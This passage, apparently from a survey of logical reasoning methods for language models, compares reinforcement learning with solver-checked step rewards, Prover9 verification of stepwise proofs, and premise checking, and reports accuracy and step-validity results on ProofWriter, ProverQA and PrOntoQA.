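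The reward for a step is 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step misapplies the named rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if the step passes every check. A program also traces the final answer back through its premises. Only the steps on this path share the reward for a correct answer, so a valid step that the answer doesn't depend on gets none of it.

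Zhang and colleagues trained the model on ProverQA, a set of logic problems made with the help of a theorem prover, and tested it on ProofWriter. The table compares its results, in percentages, with those of the original model and ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Correct answers | Steps whose conclusion follows | Steps that also apply their rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 77.1 | 51.8 |
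| Fine-tuning | 82.2 | 64.7 | 41.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with solver | 94.9 | 97.6 | 85.5 |

Fine-tuning slightly improved the answers but made the steps worse. SI's trained modules were also fine-tuned, but on ProofWriter's own proofs, so the change of dataset may explain part of the decline.

An ablation on the hard ProverQA problems shows more clearly that rewarding correct answers was far from enough to produce valid proofs. Removing the solver's step checks from training lowered Qwen3-8B's answer accuracy only from 92.6% to 90.3%, but the share of steps that passed the strictest check fell from 90.2% to 57.7%.

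### Letting a prover finish the job

Canoğlu and Qara leave the language model as it is and check its work afterwards. The model writes a proof in small steps, citing the premises of each, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". A second stage translates each step into formal logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 tests each one separately. If the model answered "uncertain", Prover9 then tries to prove the statement or its negation from the original context and the steps that passed.

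This keeps SI's small steps and cited premises, but the model writes all the steps in one pass and can see the question as it does so. The pipeline relies on the prover instead of trusting the inference module, and the prover also takes over from the halter when the model stops without a definite answer. For example, if a model derives that the lion is nice and then answers "uncertain", the prover could use rule 5 to conclude that the lion visits the lion.

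Across five recent models and three datasets whose questions have three possible answers, 93% of the steps passed. The models' main fault, like FaiRR's in 2022, was stopping too soon. On ProofWriter, they answered "uncertain" to 18.7% of the questions that had a definite answer. The prover changed 110 answers on that dataset, and 98.2% of the changes were right, which raised average accuracy by 9.4 points to 96.8%.

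The results also support keeping steps small, as SI does. The prover rejected only 2.8% of steps that applied a single if-then rule, but between 21.5% and 28.7% of those that merged several inferences or only asserted a paraphrase. Some of these rejections may be due to bad translations, but shorter steps are at least easier to check.

The step-by-step method isn't needed for ProofWriter alone, where translating the whole problem into logic and giving it to Prover9 scored about the same, at 97.2%. It helps more with problems that are harder to translate, such as the hard part of ProverQA, where it averaged 78.8%, compared with 71.5% for whole-problem translation.

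The system doesn't certify every answer. When the model answers "true" or "false", the system keeps that answer even if some of the model's steps fail. Failed steps are still a warning that the answer may be wrong. On ProofWriter, the models' own answers were right 91.3% of the time when every step passed and 65.5% when only some did.

A solver also checks only the formulas it receives. When the translated premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and such contradictions caused 41 of the 52 wrong changes that Canoğlu and Qara examined. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether the source supports each premise before the solver uses it. On questions about contracts, this check removed a quarter of the wrong answers that remained after two separate readings by a DeepSeek model were compared, but the system then answered fewer questions.

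They also bar the model from entering a statement as a fact if only a rule should establish it. This stops the model from adding the answer to the premises. The restriction wouldn't work on the lion problem, because "visits the lion" occurs both in a given fact and in the conclusions of two rules.

### What current models score without a pipeline

Recent models do well on these datasets when simply prompted. Canoğlu and Qara tested five, mostly small and cheap versions, without letting them write out any reasoning. On ProofWriter, they averaged 83.2%, ranging from 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 96.4% for GPT-5 Nano; short written reasoning raised the average to 87.0%. On PrOntoQA, four of the five got every question right without written reasoning, and the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rose from 76.0% to 98.0% with written reasoning. Older small models are much weaker. Fang, Thai and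 Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, measured 50.7% for Llama-3.1-8B on three-step ProofWriter problems and 70.6% on five-step PrOntoQA, both with chain of thought. Answer accuracy on PrOntoQA therefore no longer separates good systems, and ProofWriter is close to that point. These scores don't measure whether a model can write a valid proof. GPT-5 Nano did slightly better on ProofWriter when it gave only the answer than when it also wrote out its reasoning (96.0%), so a user who wants the most accurate answer may have no proof to check.
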